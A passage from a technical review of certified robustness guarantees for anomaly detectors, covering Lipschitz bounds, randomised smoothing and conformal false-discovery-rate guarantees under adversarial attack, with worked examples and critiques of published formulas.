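These are the clean error rates at two shifted thresholds, so the evaluator can compute both from the clean scores without running an attack. In the Gaussian example, normal scores center on 0, anomaly scores center on 3, and the threshold is 1.645. If Kε is 0.5, the false-negative rate can rise from 8.8% to at most 19.6%, and the false-positive rate from 5.0% to at most 12.6%. If Kε is 1.5, the limits are 55.8% and 44.2%. Shifting every score by 1.5 produced exactly these rates, so an attack that achieved that shift would leave no gap between the measured error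 rates and the proven limits.

Similarly, when the attacker changes both anomalies and normal inputs, AUROC is at least the share of anomaly-normal pairs in which the anomaly's clean score exceeds the normal input's by more than 2Kε. In the example, that share is 92.1% for Kε = 0.5 and 50% for Kε = 1.5. All these limits are exact for the test set, but estimates for future inputs still have sampling error.

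### The price of changing norms

An L2 certificate covers much less under an L∞ budget. If each of n features can change by up to ε, the whole change can reach an L2 length of ε√n. In 100 dimensions, the anomaly with a certified L2 radius of 1.0 has a guaranteed L∞ radius of only 1.0/√100 = 0.1. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the guaranteed radius is 0.0026, or about two-thirds of one brightness step.

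If the attacker can change only k features, √k replaces √n. For an attacker who can change 4 of the 100 features, the guaranteed L∞ radius is 0.5.

The conversion assumes that the score is equally sensitive to every feature, as a linear score with equal weights is. For other scores, it may give an L∞ radius that is far too small. If the score depends on a single feature, the L∞ and L2 radii are equal, so the converted radius is too small by a factor of √n.

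*ARTA* (2026), a paper on detectors for multi-sensor time series, assumes that the score is Lipschitz in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. This assumption suits an attacker who can alter only a few readings. If all n readings can change by ε, the L1 norm of the change can reach nε, and the bound is usually too large to be useful. *ARTA* notes that its result does not guarantee robustness globally.

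### Every ReLU network has a constant, but it may be huge

Li and colleagues point out that their network is Lipschitz because it uses ReLU units, and the same holds for every ReLU network with finite weights. A ReLU unit never increases the distance between two inputs, and a linear layer stretches distances by at most its largest singular value, called its spectral norm. The product of all the layers' spectral norms is therefore a valid L.

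The property is therefore of little use until someone computes L. If three layers each have a spectral norm of 3, the product is 27, K is 28, and the anomaly's certified radius falls from 1.0 to 0.18. If each norm is 100, the radius is 0.000005. The product is usually far above the true constant, because the inputs one layer stretches most are rarely the ones the next layer stretches most.

The largest gradient found on a sample of inputs is only a lower bound on L. It can't support a certificate, because the score may be steeper elsewhere. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) reports largest gradients from 27 to 1,421 for ordinary networks on five toy datasets with only two features. A large L isn't a weakness in itself, because the certificate depends on the ratio between L and the score's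 distance to the threshold. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both by 100 and leaves that ratio unchanged.

Li and colleagues mention two ways to control L. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by their spectral norm, which caps the product of these norms but also restricts what the network can learn. A gradient penalty discourages steep gradients at the points sampled during training, but gives no guarantee about other points.

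### A detector with a constant of 1

Béthune and colleagues instead build the limit into the network. Their detector, OCSDF, uses linear layers that preserve lengths and units that only sort their inputs, so the network is 1-Lipschitz. It learns the distance to the boundary of the normal data, positive inside and negative outside. Reversing the sign gives an anomaly score with K = 1, so the certified radius is the difference between the score and the threshold. The training data contains no real anomalies, so OCSDF generates artificial ones by moving random points towards its current boundary.

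The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, that OCSDF guarantees when an attacker changes both normal inputs and anomalies. Each class serves as the normal class in turn.

| L2 budget | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5 | 57.4 |
| 8/255 | 93.2 | 53.1 |
| 16/255 | 89.9 | 48.8 |
| 36/255 | 78.4 | 38.4 |
| 72/255 | 57.5 | 22.5 |

The averages combine very different results for individual digits. At 72/255, the guarantee is 96.2% when the digit 0 is normal but only 14.1% when the digit 2 is. On CIFAR-10, the clean AUROC is already close to chance, so there is little detection performance for an attack to reduce.

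These budgets are also much smaller than they look, because they limit the L2 length of the whole change. The largest is 0.28, while Lo and colleagues' L∞ budget of 25/255 allows an L2 length of about 2.7 on an MNIST image, nearly ten times as much.

The paper's formula for certified AUROC moves the scores of normal inputs away from those of anomalies, which would raise AUROC instead of lowering it. The reported results fall as the budget grows, so the error is probably only in the printed formula, but anyone implementing it should check the direction of the shift.

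### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant for the original detector. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, runs the detector on each copy, and raises an alarm if most copies do. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy raises an alarm. A change δ moves the centre of the noise, which can lower that probability to no less than

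Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The majority still raises an alarm as long as this is above one half, so the certified L2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.125 and p = 0.9, it is 0.16. The same argument protects normal inputs against false alarms.

The evaluator can only estimate p by sampling, so the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, and the number of copies limits the radius. If all 100 copies raise an alarm, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. With 1,000 copies, the maximum radius is about 2.5σ.

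Cao and colleagues applied smoothing to AdvRAD, their diffusion-based detector, on four products from MVTec AD. The next table compares the smoothed detector's certified AUROC at σ = 0.25 with the unsmoothed detector's AUROC under the strongest of three L2 attacks (PGD and two versions of AutoAttack). All figures are percentages.

| Product | Smoothed, no attack | Smoothed, certified at 0.2 | Ordinary, attacked at 0.2 |
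|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 66.5 | 12.4 | 87.6 |
| Grid | 99.6 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| Toothbrush | 100 | 91.7 | 84.2 |
| Wood | 96.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

For toothbrushes, the attack got below the certified value. This can happen because the certificate covers only the smoothed detector, which the attack did not target. To measure the gap between the bounds, an evaluator would have to attack the smoothed detector too.

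More noise allows a larger radius but can hide the defect. On bottles, clean AUROC is 99.9% at σ = 0.125 and 66.5% at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.125, the certified AUROC for bottles is still 92.0% at a radius of 0.1, but at a radius of 0.2 it is 0 for all four products. The zeros probably come from the number of copies rather than from AdvRAD, because at a low enough threshold every copy raises an alarm and only the limit that sampling places on the radius can prevent a certificate. With 100 copies that limit is 1.5σ, which would produce exactly the zeros that Cao and colleagues report.

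The L∞ budget in AdvRAD's main tests allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to about 3.5, which is 17 times the largest certified radius. The certificates therefore don't confirm AdvRAD's results against L∞ attacks.

The theorem also wrongly draws a conclusion about the average score of the noisy copies from the share that score above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, 90% of copies score 1.05 and the rest score 0. Most copies are above the threshold, but their average is 0.945, so a detector that used the average would not raise an alarm. The guarantee holds for a majority vote or a median, but Cao and colleagues used the average, so their figures may not strictly hold.

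Smoothing takes a lot of computation because each copy needs its own run of the detector. AdvRAD takes 0.5 seconds per image on an Nvidia K80, an old graphics card. Running 1,000 copies one at a time would take over eight minutes per image, though newer hardware that processes copies in parallel would be much faster.

### Smoothing scores and allowing for delays

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses the median. Anomaly scores can be arbitrarily high, so a few extreme values can make bounds on the average very loose, but they barely affect the median. With noise of σ = 0.5, an input change of L2 length 0.25 can't move the median score outside the range between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy scores at the clean input. If the 31st percentile is above the threshold, no such change can suppress the alarm.

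The next step converts the L2 radius r to a radius under dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that aligns two series before comparing them, so that a short delay counts for little. The conversion uses R, which measures how much the series varies locally. R is the L2 norm of the vector that holds, for each reading, the largest difference from any reading within a few time steps. If r is no larger than R, the certified DTW radius is zero.

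When r is larger than R, the published formula can overstate the DTW radius. For 50 readings that alternate between 0 and 0.1, with r = 1, the formula gives a DTW radius of 0.61. But a series that alternates between 0.142 and −0.042 is only about 0.36 away in DTW and already just outside the L2 radius, so the decision is not guaranteed to stay the same there. A safe radius is r − R, or 0.29 here, because the L2 distance between two series is never more than R plus their DTW distance.

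Liu and colleagues count certified true positives and certified true negatives separately, which gives a limit for each type of error at a fixed threshold. On data from the SMAP satellite, they report a certified F1 of about 50% against false-negative attacks with a DTW budget of 0.2. That figure may be too high because of the error in the conversion. Their method also runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of every input.

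### When the guarantee covers false discoveries

Conformal novelty detection offers another kind of guarantee, a limit on the false discovery rate (FDR). The FDR is the expected share of alarms that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that trigger alarms, so the two rates can differ greatly. If 1,000 inputs include 100 anomalies and the detector raises 95 true alarms and 10 false ones, 9.5% of its alarms are false, but its false-positive rate is only 1.1%.

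The method holds back some normal examples and compares each test input's score with theirs:

p-value = (1 + number of held-out examples with higher scores) / (1 + number of held-out examples)

It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For m test inputs and a target FDR of α, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and raises an alarm on the k inputs with the smallest p-values. On clean data, the FDR is at most α if the normal test inputs are statistically interchangeable with the held-out examples.

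An attacker who alters normal test inputs breaks that condition. Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences for AdaDetect in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*. AdaDetect learns its score from known normal examples and the unlabelled test inputs together, so after an attack it retrains on the altered inputs.

Their oracle attacker knows the algorithm, all the data and the true labels. This attacker chooses a fixed number a of the m₀ normal test inputs, trains a classifier on the true labels, and pushes the chosen inputs across its boundary. For any such attack that treats the remaining normal inputs interchangeably, Zhang and colleagues prove that

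FDR ≤ α(m₀ − a)/m + a · E[1/max(R, 1)]

where R is now the number of alarms after the attack and E is an average over repeated datasets. The first term covers the unaltered normal inputs, which are still interchangeable with the held-out examples. The second assumes that every altered input becomes a false alarm. With 1,000 test inputs, 900 of them normal, α = 10%, 200 altered inputs and 300 alarms, the limit is 7% + 66.7% = 73.7%.

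This bound depends on how many inputs the attacker alters, not on how far each one moves. Calculating it requires the number of alarms after the attack, so an operator can't do so in advance without assuming a value. In one Gaussian example with 100 anomalies among 1,000 inputs, the bound guarantees that the FDR stays within 10% only if the attacker alters a single input. With 300 anomalies, the guarantee holds for up to nine altered inputs.

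The practical attacker has only the test inputs and AdaDetect's decisions on them. They train a substitute classifier on those decisions and alter inputs that AdaDetect did not flag, preferably those closest to being flagged. Finding the closest inputs also requires the inputs' p-values or an estimate of them, although Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as needing only the decisions.

The table gives the average FDR in percent over 20 runs with α = 10%. The detector and the attacker both used random forests. Each test set had 900 normal inputs and 100 anomalies. Both attacks used Boundary Attack, which needs only the substitute classifier's decisions.

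| Dataset | No attack | Practical, 10 altered | Practical, 200 altered | Oracle, 200 altered | Estimated limit, 200 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 8 | 10 | 64 | 61 | 85 |
| Shuttle | 1 | 9 | 70 | 68 | 73 |
| KDD | 4 | 9 | 67 | 65 | 69 |
| Mammography | 4 | 7 | 57 | 61 | 88 |

Altering 10 inputs left the FDR at or below its target, but altering 200 made most alarms false. The oracle attack isn't the worst case, although the paper calls it that, because the practical attack slightly outperformed it on three datasets. The damage was within two points of the estimated limit on KDD and 27 points from it on mammography.

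The share of anomalies detected rose during these attacks, from 78% to 95% on the credit card data under the practical attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that some of the inputs pushed towards an alarm were real anomalies. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure probably contributed too, because its cutoff rises with the number of alarms. The false-positive rate on the credit card data, calculated from these averages, rose from roughly 0.8% to 19%, which is much lower than the FDR of 64%.

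A second method, by Bates and colleagues, learns its score from normal examples alone. The practical attack on 200 of 2,000 test inputs raised its FDR from 8–10% to 41–69%. A statistical adjustment that makes the guarantee hold for one particular set of held-out examples did not consistently protect the method.

The attacks search for the smallest L2 change that crosses the substitute's boundary, but set no limit on its size. Some altered inputs may therefore have become real anomalies, in which case the alarms were correct. For the method by Bates and colleagues, the attacker even trained the substitute to recognise only the most extreme anomalies, so that the attack would push normal inputs further.

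The FDR guarantee also does not limit how many anomalies the detector misses. If an attacker alters only the anomalies, the normal inputs can remain interchangeable with the held-out examples, and the FDR can stay below 10% even if the detector misses every anomaly.
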